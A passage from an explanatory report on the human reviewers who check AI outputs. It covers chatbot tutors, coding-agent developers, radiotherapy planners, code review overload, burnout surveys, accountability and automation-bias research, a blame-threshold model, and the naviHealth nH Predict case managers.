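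The most detailed account of review as an everyday task comes from a statistics course at a German university. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Cedric Faas and colleagues followed the course's eight tutors for three months while 159 students used an AI chatbot for help with weekly exercises. Besides teaching and marking, the tutors had to read anonymised conversations and comment on the chatbot's behaviour in at least five of them a week. They could choose which conversations to read, since nobody could have reviewed all 2,493 interactions as they happened.

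One researcher sat in on twelve weekly staff meetings and took notes. The tutors also completed four questionnaires and attended workshops after six and twelve weeks. The researchers introduced a new version of the reviewing screen in week nine, so the tutors used it for only about three weeks.

The researchers organised what they learned around SMART, a model from the psychology of work that names five characteristics of a good job.

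| Characteristic | What it means for a reviewer | What the tutors reported |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | The work uses varied skills and has a purpose | Repetitive, and at first mostly meaningless |
| Mastery | She understands the AI and her role, and gets feedback | Unsure what the assistant should do and whether their comments helped |
| Autonomous | She can decide when and how to review | Mostly satisfied |
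| Relational | She has contact with colleagues and with the people affected | Little connection with students through the task |
| Tolerable | The workload is manageable and her duties don't conflict | Mostly manageable, but not clearly worth the effort |

Six tutors complained about the repetition in the first workshop, and all eight did in the second. Their other main complaint was that their comments seemed to have no effect. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them change what students saw, so the comments were used to alter the assistant only once, in week nine. Only one tutor's ratings of mastery rose between weeks five and nine, although people usually feel more competent at a task as they practise it.

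The tutors also had no agreed standard for what counted as an error. One noticed that they had criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that a better screen could reveal such disagreements but not settle them, because somebody in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave. A missing standard would also expose a bank employee to blame. If the bank never specifies how much a short credit history should matter, a manager can call her decision a mistake whether she approves or refuses the loan.

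The demand-control model only partly explains this. The tutors had a modest workload and chose their own methods, so the model would predict little strain, and they did find the demands manageable. But they found the work dull, doubted that it mattered, and mentioned it less and less in their weekly meetings. That resembles the loss of initiative Karasek expected in passive jobs, even though the tutors rated their autonomy highly.

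One explanation is that the tutors had freedom over their work but little power over the assistant. The questionnaire covered whether they could decide the order of their tasks and make decisions on their own, but not whether the assistant changed as a result. A bank employee could report a great deal of autonomy because she chooses which files to open, even if the bank ignores every objection she records. The study can't test the model's main prediction, though, because none of the tutors had a job that combined heavy demands with low control.

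The tutors do not seem to have faced much blame either. They read conversations after the students had received the answers, so they could not have stopped a bad answer, and the study describes no penalty for missing an error. The questionnaire had questions about constant pressure and about doing things that one person accepts and another does not, but none about blame or burnout. German and European public bodies funded the research. None of the researchers taught the course, which may have made it easier for the tutors to complain.

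### What a new screen could change

The new version of the screen added five features. The tutors particularly valued a filter for length and other criteria, because it let them spend their time on the interesting conversations. They also liked a page for sharing conversations with each other, which they had already been doing through private channels. An inbox showed them comments on their own reviews, though one tutor wanted comments more often. Tutors could also send messages to students, who could not reply, and save conversations for later. One tutor saved doubtful cases to bring to the teaching assistants.

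For the sixth change, the researchers summarised the tutors' past comments and rewrote the assistant's instructions, mainly so that it would explain context more briefly and give less away in its hints. After the changes, ratings of mastery rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for the eighth. However, in the second workshop, all eight still brought up the uncertain effect of their work.

Other ratings worsened. The tutors found the work somewhat less tolerable over time, perhaps because their own studies became more demanding towards the end of the semester. All but one rated it no more relational than before, despite praising the sharing page. The researchers suspect that the page made the tutors notice how little contact the task had given them. The study had only eight tutors and no comparison group, so the effect of the new screen can't be separated from that of the time of year.

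### Feeling responsible for the grades

Earlier workshops by some of the same researchers brought out more discomfort about responsibility. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, they recruited 12 people with experience of grading in psychology or computer science and divided them into four groups. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for two exercises, each with 41 student answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading everything themselves, then realised they could not finish.

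Some participants felt useless, bored or tired. One group linked its unease to responsibility for possible errors, and a member argued that somebody had to answer for the grade and the AI could not. Another participant, who focused on answers with full marks, felt bad about taking points away from students. But a participant who looked for students the AI might wrongly fail had a better experience. One in a different group felt less lonely and more secure because the AI shared responsibility for the outcome.

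No student's grade depended on the exercise. The researchers used a language model to write the computer science answers and took the psychology answers from anonymised exams. Some participants felt responsible anyway, which suggests that being given the role can by itself create a sense of accountability, consistent with earlier research on felt accountability. A 20-minute exercise can't show whether the feeling would last or wear anyone down.

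When the groups designed their own screens, two of them left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer and kept only one for finishing the whole task, because they wanted to discourage reviewers from regrading everything. The design would also make it harder to blame a reviewer for a particular grade, since she would not have clicked to approve it.

### Approval without exhaustion

Reviewers can slip into routine approval without being exhausted or afraid. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who worked with software agents, AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks with some independence. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience. They could set rules for an agent in advance, agree a plan with it, watch it work and review the result, but several felt they had little control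 over what it did. One developer, who used an agent that another team had set up, found it easier to stop the agent and start again when it went wrong than to correct it.

Developers found reviewing an agent's code slower than reviewing their own. They also felt they had to review it again after every correction, since the agent might have changed something else. To save time, they relied on four shortcuts:

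- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and checked the plan instead of the work.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject well enough to judge.

The last shortcut is an example of how a person can have authority without epistemic access. A developer may be free to reject code that uses an unfamiliar library but lack good grounds for doing so. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than people can follow, though they at first disagreed among themselves about whether to see the shortcuts as coping mechanisms or as risks.

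Developers let agents work freely on prototypes but were stricter with code that other software depended on. One developer read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues would make decisions that relied on him knowing exactly how the code worked.

Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Developers elsewhere were often reluctant to take part because of confidentiality agreements. The researchers did not measure strain, and they held the interviews in July and August 2025, before more capable coding models came out that autumn and winter.

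A longer study, *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026), found a similar drift in medicine. The researchers spent a year with staff who used an AI system to plan radiation treatment for cancer at a hospital group with five sites in North America. The 42 participants included doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, the specialists who design the treatment plans. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which staff explained their work as they did it.

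Planning became 15% faster, and the plans improved slightly. But one senior doctor admitted, "I approve too quickly". A dosimetrist who used to make three or four plans by hand for comparison now often stopped at one or two, because the AI's plan looked good enough. Others feared becoming "rubber stampers". Staff were more careful with complex or rare cases, although less experienced colleagues sometimes trusted the system even on those.

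By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. One said she would struggle to keep up with her caseload without the AI. This kind of skill loss matters for blame because it makes reviewers less able to judge a plan but leaves their formal authority intact. The hospital could still expect them to catch bad plans after they had lost some of the practice that had helped them do so.

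In these accounts, staff approved more readily mainly because it was convenient and the system was usually right. The four-step argument leaves out this cause, which may be common. If a bank relieved its employee's exhaustion, she might still approve almost everything.

During the year, the researchers added a feature that let clinicians see who had changed a plan, when and why. Managers could not see these records, and the hospital kept them separate from performance measures. Clinicians considered this "safe enough". This suggests that reviewers may be willing to explain their decisions to each other if nobody can use the explanations against them.

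Ehsan and colleagues had no comparison group, and their feature changed the workplace they were studying. Most of the evidence of declining skill came from staff's own accounts. An informal exercise supported these accounts: a couple of dosimetrists made a plan without the AI and took longer than they once had. Samir Passi of Microsoft worked on both this study and the interviews with developers, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

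### More work than people can read

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

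The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The approximate counts below combine these percentages with the growth in volume, for every 100 pull requests at the start.

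| What happened to the pull requests | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 145 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for detailed review and dealt with the extra work by approving it. The records can't show whether this was rubber-stamping, in which reviewers no longer formed their own judgment, because a reviewer may read code carefully and have nothing to add. Automated reviewers also covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19%, and may already have pointed out the obvious problems.

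Code quality showed no sharp drop. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers caution that these measures miss many defects, as well as code that works now but will be hard to maintain.

The silent approvals are a problem for a reviewer worried about blame, even if the code is sound. Her name is on twice as many decisions as before, and most of the new ones have no comment showing what she checked. She may be safer when nobody reviews a change, because there is no reviewer to blame. Reviewers in the study were not asked whether they worried about this, whether they felt free to reject code when the company wanted more of it, or how tired they were. Developers worked slightly more, with active days rising from 14.1 to 15.2 a month and activity outside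 normal hours from 7% to 11%, but these figures cover writing code as well as reviewing it.

The company gave its engineers unlimited use of commercial AI tools, so its output may have grown faster than most firms' would. But unlike the interviews, the study covers everyone's recorded behaviour over more than two years. It is the best evidence that AI can increase the volume of work faster than an organisation adds reviewers.

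In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang of Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand describe the same pressure on experts who review AI-written reports and presentations. They write that the author of a document once did about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that these shares have now reversed. Reviewers who can't keep up sometimes have to "let it go". Tate and Yang report burnout, low job satisfaction and high turnover among experts in the organisations they spoke with. They also warn that if these experts leave, their replacements may be junior staff who trust AI more and sign off its work faster.

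The shares can reverse even if each document takes no longer to review. Suppose a report once took its author eight hours and its reviewer two. If AI cuts the author's time to half an hour and the reviewer still needs two hours, the reviewer's share rises from 20% to 80%. The reviewer would be overloaded only if more reports arrived or each needed more correction, and Tate and Yang say both happen.

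Their article is an opinion piece that draws on an industry panel for business students. They do not report how many organisations or reviewers their claims cover, or how burnout was measured. The article directly links reviewers' responsibility, overload, burnout and hasty approval, but its evidence for the link is testimony from people in the industry.

### Surveys of exhaustion

Radiologists provide the largest body of survey data. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, found that radiologists in China who used AI were more likely to be burned out. The association was stronger among those who used AI more, had a heavy workload, or were less accepting of AI.

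*Radiologist burnout*, a review of this research, describes a survey of 6,726 radiologists, of whom 3,017 used AI. After weighting, 40.9% of the AI users were burned out, compared with 38.6% of the others. This is a small difference, about two more in every hundred, and a sample this large can detect differences that would matter little in any one department.

The survey also took place at a single point in time. Hospitals with too many scans and too few radiologists have more reason to buy AI, and their staff may have been exhausted already. The stronger association with greater use may have a similar explanation, since the busiest radiologists may also use AI most. By contrast, in another Chinese survey, by Fang and colleagues, of radiologists and technologists at 68 public hospitals, the review reports that radiologists who had used AI for longer tended to report less burnout. People may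 adapt to the software over time, or those it exhausts may stop using it or leave.

Not everyone who uses AI at work reviews its output. One radiologist may spend the day checking the software's findings, while another uses it to decide which scans to read first. Researchers who group them together could miss a serious problem among reviewers, or mistake strain from other parts of the job for strain from reviewing.

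*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies. It defines "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (Axios, 2026) reports that 14% of respondents who used AI said they had experienced it, and that people who used several tools or oversaw several AI agents were most at risk.

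Workers who did a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to *Harvard Study Finds 'AI Brain Fry' Affecting 14% of Heavy AI Users*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. Despite the headline, the researchers came from BCG and the University of California, Riverside, and published in the *Harvard Business Review*. The figures are second-hand and show an association, which might arise because demanding jobs involve more oversight.

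Fatigue rates varied by occupation. The trade publication ITPro lists 26% in marketing, 19% in human resources and 18% in software development, but about 9% in management and leadership. Managers typically answer for more than their staff do, so this pattern doesn't suggest that responsibility alone causes the fatigue. More control over their work may protect them, or they may spend less time checking AI output.

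The survey's central question was whether people had ever experienced this kind of fatigue, so even a single bad afternoon could count, and respondents had to judge for themselves whether AI was the cause. Burnout is a lasting state, and AI may affect it differently from fatigue. According to an extract in beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), some ways of using AI caused fatigue while others could help reduce burnout. BCG has a commercial interest in the subject, since consultancies sell advice on how to organise work around new technology.

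### Accountability, authority and burnout together

None of these studies reports accountability, authority and burnout for the same reviewers. Liu and colleagues measured burnout, but their main results concern workload and attitudes to AI, not whether a radiologist could overrule the software or expected blame for doing so. The tutors rated their autonomy but not their exhaustion or exposure to blame. He and colleagues, who counted approvals, did not ask about any of the three. Responsibility appears mostly in remarks, such as those the graders made in the workshops. Only the account from the industry panel links it to reviewers' burnout.

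Combining the separate results can't fill this gap, because each may describe different reviewers. The radiologists who burned out may have had full authority but too many scans, while those who feared blame may have been coping well. To find out, researchers would have to repeatedly ask the same people how much they are held responsible for, what they can change and how exhausted they are.

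## Does accountability make reviewers careful or defensive?

Accountability can make reviewers careful or defensive, depending on what they must answer for and how they expect to be judged. A bank employee who expects to explain a decision may read the application more closely and find a mistake in the software's recommendation. Or she may look for the decision that is easiest to explain, which is often to agree with the software. The argument about reviewers rests on the assumption that fear of blame makes them defensive.

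### When accountability improves judgment

Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite experiments with mixed results. In some, accountable people estimated probabilities more accurately and took evidence against their own views more seriously. In others, they grew defensive, stuck with failing courses of action or let information of little value distract them. In *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising decisions, accountable participants became more confident in their predictions whether or not the predictions were accurate.

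*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed this research to find when accountability weakens or strengthens biases. According to *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), the review found that accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before deciding and did not know their audience. Someone who learns of it afterwards can only defend a choice she has already made. If she doesn't know her audience, she has no particular opinion to agree with, so she has to prepare for objections from any direction.

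Wilkins points out that people at work usually know what their audience wants. The bank employee knows that her bank chose the software, and she sees its recommendation before she decides. She may reasonably conclude that her manager would like her to agree. Even if the bank told her in advance that it would review her decisions, her situation would meet only one of the two conditions.

The choice between process and outcome accountability affects judgment as well as strain. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that most laboratory research favours process accountability. People who had to explain their reasoning searched for information more thoroughly, estimated probabilities better and were less likely to keep putting money into failing projects. Some psychologists think this is because outcome accountability is more stressful and the stress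 makes people's thinking rigid.

Patil and colleagues doubt that this evidence applies to organisations. In most of the experiments, people accountable for their process did not know which procedures the evaluator considered good, so they had to think broadly. Employees usually know the accepted procedure and may follow it to look reasonable, even if it is flawed. If the bank's procedure is to read the recommendation, check the applicant's income and confirm, the employee can follow every step and still confirm a wrongful refusal.

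The experimenters may also have treated the two groups differently. They typically told people accountable for their process that someone would interview them about their decisions, which may have suggested respect for their opinions. People accountable for outcomes often had no interview and were paid for correct answers. Patil and colleagues suggest that the friendlier treatment may explain some of the benefit. A manager who asks the bank employee to help him understand a decision could therefore get a more thoughtful answer than one who tells her to defend it, although both ask about process.

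Outcome accountability did better in a ten-month forecasting tournament in which researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand participants to different kinds of accountability. Those who answered for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But political forecasters eventually find out whether they were right. The bank employee rarely does, so she would have much less chance to improve.

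### Accountability and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated recommendations. It can lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a faulty recommendation without checking it or despite evidence against it. Most experiments on accountability and automation bias come from aviation and military tasks. Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025) still described research on the bias in modern AI-driven workplaces as limited.

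*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flight tasks. They kept a marker on a moving target, watched gauges and pressed a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half had an automated aid that told them when to respond. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and other instruments were always accurate.

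The aid missed six of the 100 events. Students who had it overlooked an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without an aid overlooked 0.18. The aid also gave six recommendations that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

The students made these mistakes even though they underestimated the aid, guessing that it notified them correctly about 81% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They also found the task just as difficult as the students without the aid did. A reviewer may therefore follow software she only partly trusts, even if nobody has threatened to punish her for disagreeing with it. The aid was still useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it.

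Accountability appears to reduce these errors in some settings. Wilkins cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, published in 2000, in which accountable participants made fewer errors of omission and commission. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar test in which 52 students had to identify targets in a combat simulation using an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable students.

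The results for professional pilots were less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, gave pilots simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of them accountable had no significant effect on performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more. Pilots already answer for their passengers' safety, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little. It is also possible that conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more, without the feeling causing the checking.

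Like the pilots, reviewers do the work for a living and already have a manager, so telling the bank employee again that she is accountable might change little. She might respond more to signs that someone will read her reasons.

Wilkins tested whether accountability works when no authority figure is present. He told half of his 40 participants that someone would interview them after a computer game and told the rest that he was not collecting data. The groups differed in their scores and in how many resources they shared with an automated partner, but not significantly in how demanding they found the game. The second group may have thought the game didn't matter, so the difference may not come from accountability alone. Wilkins notes that most such experiments are short and that nobody knows how long the effects last.

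### When is it safer to agree?

Even a careful reviewer has to decide what to do with her doubts. Suppose she thinks there is a probability p that the software's recommendation is wrong. Let F be the blame she expects for following a wrong recommendation, O the blame for overriding a correct one, and c the cost of any override, such as writing a justification. If she cares only about protecting herself, she compares two expected costs:

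Cost of following = pF

Cost of overriding = (1 − p)O + c

She overrides when following would cost her more, which happens when:

p > (O + c) / (F + O)

With F = 10, O = 30 and c = 2, the threshold is 32/40, or 0.8, so she will confirm a recommendation she thinks is 70% likely to be wrong. That is a defensive decision, because she believes overriding would be better. With F = 30 and O = 10, the threshold falls to 12/40, or 0.3, and she will override a recommendation she thinks is 60% likely to be right. Fear of blame can therefore produce needless overrides as well as rubber-stamping.

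An invented set of 1,000 applications shows the effect on decisions. The employee thinks the software has a 2% chance of being wrong on each of 900 applications, 40% on each of another 50, 60% on each of 30 and 90% on each of the last 20. If her estimates are accurate, the software makes 74 mistakes. The table keeps c at 2 and varies only the blame.

| F | O | She overrides if p exceeds | Mistakes she lets through | Correct recommendations she overturns | Total wrong decisions |
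|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0.80 | 56 | 2 | 58 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.55 | 38 | 14 | 52 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.30 | 18 | 44 | 62 |

Punishing her more for missed mistakes reduces them from 56 to 18, but it raises the total number of wrong decisions because she overturns many more correct recommendations. If she had the time and information to decide correctly on the 80 applications with a 40% or 60% chance of error, only 20 wrong decisions would remain under any of these penalties. A bank that looked only at missed mistakes might think harsher blame had made her more careful, when it had only made her more willing to override recommendations.

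Tetlock and Mellers make the same distinction for intelligence analysts, using signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how much evidence they need before acting. Three analysts may be equally good at recognising countries that are developing nuclear weapons, but one who fears missing a case will raise many more false alarms than the others. Tetlock and Mellers therefore ask whether stronger accountability for outcomes would make analysts more accurate or only change which errors they make.

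Blame also depends on which mistakes get noticed. The bank will notice an unpaid loan if the employee wrongly overturns a refusal, but if she wrongly confirms one, it will probably never discover that the applicant would have repaid. For refusals, F might be 1 and O might be 30. With c at 2, the threshold is 32/31, which is more than 1, so she will never overturn a refusal, even if she is certain it is wrong. For approvals, the values of F and O are reversed and the threshold falls to 3/31, so she will overturn an approval if she thinks there is more than about a 10% chance that it is wrong.

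The trouble of explaining an override, c, can have a similar effect. If c is at least as large as F, the blame for following a bad recommendation, then the threshold is 1 or more and she has no selfish reason ever to override.

The formula also suggests that more blame won't help the employee find mistakes she has no way of recognising. If she cannot tell the 1,000 applications apart, then as far as she knows the software has a 7.4% chance of being wrong on each, and she will confirm them all under any of the penalties in the table. With O at 10 and c at 2, F would have to exceed about 152 before she overrode any, and then she would override all 1,000, including the 926 on which the software was right.

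Real reviewers have options and motives that the formula leaves out. The employee might ask a colleague, send the application to a specialist or overturn a refusal because she thinks it is unfair. She is also unlikely to be able to predict her manager's reaction well enough to put numbers on the penalties. The formula is useful mainly for predicting which way a frightened reviewer will err.

Research on other occupations supports the assumption that people seek safety in choices others will accept. Tetlock and Mellers cite studies in which mutual fund managers made similar choices to one another, apparently because an employer can't fire them all. They also warn that analysts who are held accountable for unpredictable outcomes may retreat to the consensus. Following the software's recommendation can offer a reviewer the same safety. Mock jurors judged a doctor who overruled an AI's standard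 advice more harshly than one who followed it, which gives doctors some reason to follow such advice.

People held accountable for accuracy can also depart from the method they are told to use. Patil and colleagues cite an experiment in which such people were less likely to follow the experimenters' rule for making judgments. They interpret this as a search for something better than the established procedure. A bank employee who distrusted the software might also override it, which could make decisions better or worse. None of these studies separately varied the penalties for following and overriding an AI system, so none tested the threshold directly.

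### Why reliable software is harder to check

A reviewer usually has to do some work to estimate whether a recommendation is wrong. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, argues that organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate this work as AI becomes more reliable. Modern AI tools tend to fail rarely but unpredictably, so most careful checks find nothing.

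A simple example, not taken from Bastani and Cachon's analysis, shows one way this could happen. Suppose that checking an application takes effort worth 1 unit to the bank employee, that checking always reveals any mistake, and that her only incentive to check is a penalty for each mistake she misses. If the software is wrong on one application in 20, checking saves her a twentieth of the penalty on average, so the penalty must exceed 20 units to make the effort worthwhile. If it is wrong on one in 1,000, the penalty must exceed 1,000 units.

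A bank can't increase penalties indefinitely, since an employee has only so much pay to lose and can resign. It could pay her for checking instead, but then it would need a way to verify that she had checked. A bank that relied on penalties alone would create a job in which blame was rare but severe. The employee would be especially exposed if the software's mistakes were also hard to see.

Making checks easier would reduce the problem. If a better screen cut the effort from 1 unit to 0.1, a penalty of just over 100 units would be enough at the lower error rate. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon likewise expects anything that speeds up or simplifies inspection to improve results.

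It also helps if people can predict where the software will fail, a lesson Kearns draws from the Wharton research in an article also called *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Software that is wrong on 1% of applications, in no pattern, gives the employee no reason to check one more than another. If the same mistakes all fell among self-employed applicants, who made up a tenth of the total, she could check only those files and find a mistake in one of every ten. AI partly generated the article's text, which Kearns edited and added to, so it is a weaker source for these recommendations than Bastani and Cachon's own work would be.

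A reviewer may be willing to override any mistake she finds but decide that looking for mistakes isn't worth the effort. Punishing her less for overrides would then have little effect, because she isn't looking for the mistakes she would override.

### Do powerless reviewers feel responsible?

The defensive explanation requires reviewers to expect blame, and the wider argument assumes that blame troubles reviewers even when they are powerless. In *Don't blame me*, Cedric Faas and colleagues tested part of this assumption with 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second flights. When the drone got into trouble, a sound alerted the participant. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant then had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

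Some participants could choose from all six actions, while for others an AI system greyed out the unsafe ones, leaving four, two or one. The correct action was always available for the first nine flights. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one crash. They then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

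Participants with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and these three groups did not differ significantly from one another. The one-option group also chose faster and made more accurate decisions in the first nine flights. The software had in effect already made the choice for them, and they avoided a crash by clicking the only button available.

This result casts doubt on the idea that people feel responsible even when they have no control. If the bank gave its employee only a "confirm" button, she might see the decisions as the software's and have little fear of blame, at least until someone blamed her.

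But most reviewers have at least two buttons. On the final flight, participants with two, four or six options could do nothing to prevent the crash, yet they felt more responsible than those with one. Having a choice seems to have been enough to make them feel responsible. The bank employee may be in the same position if she can reject a recommendation but cannot tell when she should.

Another explanation is that people with more options had made more mistakes on the earlier flights, and some may have had those crashes in mind when they answered. The study also can't show how people would feel if they faced real consequences, since participants had little experience of supervising drones and nobody could punish them for a crash. The questionnaire included items on blame, punishment, stress and tiredness, but the paper reports no results for them and refers readers to an earlier paper for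 findings on additional questions.

The paper is inconsistent about whether restricting people's choices changed how responsible they thought the AI was. According to its abstract, judgments about the AI and its developer did not change between conditions. The results section, however, reports a significant overall difference for the AI (p < 0.01), including one between the groups with one and six options. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly. The direction of the AI result is unclear from the text, so we can't tell whether participants shifted responsibility from themselves to the AI.

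Feeling less responsible also doesn't protect a person from other people's judgment. In the experiment in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020), one person in each pair worked with an automated system while the other observed. Douer and Meyer warn that users may intervene more than they need to, while observers may blame users who were right to trust the system. A reviewer who thinks the software is the real decision-maker could be badly surprised when her manager disagrees.

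### Telling defensive approval from other causes

A reviewer may approve a wrong recommendation for several reasons. The table gives four of them, with a change that should reduce each one.

| Why she approves a wrong recommendation | What she privately thinks | What should make her approve fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive approval | It is probably wrong | Less blame for mistaken overrides |
| Automation bias | It is probably right, because the software recommended it | Judging the application before seeing the recommendation |
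| Inattention | She has hardly considered it | A prompt or break that restores her attention |
| Overload | She has had no time to decide | Fewer applications an hour |

A researcher could test for defensive approval most directly by asking the employee to reconsider a sample of applications she had confirmed, with no new information and a guarantee that the bank would not see her answers. If she often disagreed with her official decisions, fear would be a likely explanation. If she still agreed with the software, her original approvals would more probably be due to automation bias or the limits of what she could know.

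The direction of her overrides would be further evidence of whether she is defensive or overloaded. If the bank started punishing unnecessary refusals instead of bad loans, a defensive employee would start to overturn doubtful refusals and confirm doubtful approvals, while an overloaded one would have no reason to change.

Records of what she opened would help identify the other causes. If she confirmed a wrongful refusal without opening the file, she may have been inattentive, short of time or unwilling to make an effort that rarely does any good. If she opened it, read the evidence against the recommendation and still thought the software was right, automation bias is more likely. Skitka's later experiments tried to distinguish people who fail to look for other information from people who see it and discount it. They presented automated and non-automated information equally clearly, so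 participants could not easily overlook either.

Overload is probably the easiest cause to test, because a bank can change the caseload without changing anything else. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, warns that time pressure and performance targets turn scrutiny into routine acceptance. If the employee caught more planted errors after the bank halved her caseload, lack of time had been at least part of the problem. If she caught no more, she might be afraid to report them or unable to see them.

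The causes can also reinforce one another. An employee who has no time to read a file can't build a case for an override, so she has more to fear from disagreeing. A bank could separate the two effects by randomly giving some reviewers a smaller caseload, some a guarantee against punishment for reasonable overrides, some both and some neither. If the guarantee helped only those with the smaller caseload, that would show that fear had been holding reviewers back, but that they also needed time to find something worth reporting.

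## What happens to reviewers in systems already in use?

In the two best-documented cases, both from American health insurance, employers made it risky or impractical for reviewers to disagree with the software, but the patients who lost out sued the companies, not the reviewers. In a third case, at a child welfare office in Pennsylvania, staff often overrode a faulty risk score. None of the three systems uses generative AI. They are older tools that predict an outcome or match codes, so they are better evidence of how employers treat reviewers than of how people cope with today's AI agents.

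Four facts about each case are relevant to the argument: how long the reviewers had, what they could see, what downsides an override had for them, and who took the blame afterwards.

### A target of 1%

Some patients who leave hospital after a stroke or a broken hip need weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing home. Medicare Advantage plans pay for this care for many older Americans. The government funds these private plans as an alternative to Medicare, its own insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, managed this care for several insurers. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compared each patient with 6 million earlier patients to predict how long the stay would last.

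In a series for the medical news outlet STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) drew on internal documents and interviews with employees to describe how staff used the prediction. Case managers collected the medical records, spoke to patients and ran the algorithm. They then either asked for more time or recommended ending payment, and a naviHealth physician made the final decision.

In 2022, naviHealth expected case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days. In 2023, it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The target applied to all of a case manager's patients combined, but it still left little room. One case manager had 27 patients, including a man with a predicted stay of 17 days. If all 27 had the same prediction, their stays would total 459 days, and 1% of that is about four and a half days, compared with nearly 14 days under the 3% target. Keeping one patient for five extra days would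 have broken the 2023 target unless another patient left early.

The 2023 calculation also included short stays, such as those of patients who soon returned to hospital. A patient whose recovery went wrong could therefore have improved the case manager's figure.

Former employees said they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late, which she blamed on her caseload. UnitedHealth said naviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor gave employees an incentive to deny it. The company said that the target was one of several performance measures, that supervisors looked into why someone missed it, and that medical directors made coverage decisions using Medicare's criteria.

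Time was also short. The case manager with 27 patients had recently had 40 in one week. In a 40-hour week, that leaves one hour per patient, including records, meetings and calls to families. The case manager said it was impossible to do all of this properly.

Staff could also get into trouble when patients appealed. Lynch said her supervisor told her that she had too many appeals, which she took to mean that she should have explained the decision to her patients better. In principle, counting appeals might discourage case managers from sending people home too early, since those patients are the most likely to object. But given how Lynch understood the message, both measures pushed her towards the predicted date. In terms of the override threshold in the previous section, asking for more time had predictable bad consequences for a case manager, while the consequences of ending a stay too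 soon were much less certain.

### Knowing the patient without deciding the case

At naviHealth, the case managers knew the patients but could not grant an extension, while the physicians who could grant one often knew little about the patient, by several accounts. When employees complained in 2021 that one physician kept rejecting their recommendations for longer stays, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A naviHealth manager told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its physicians to read every document.

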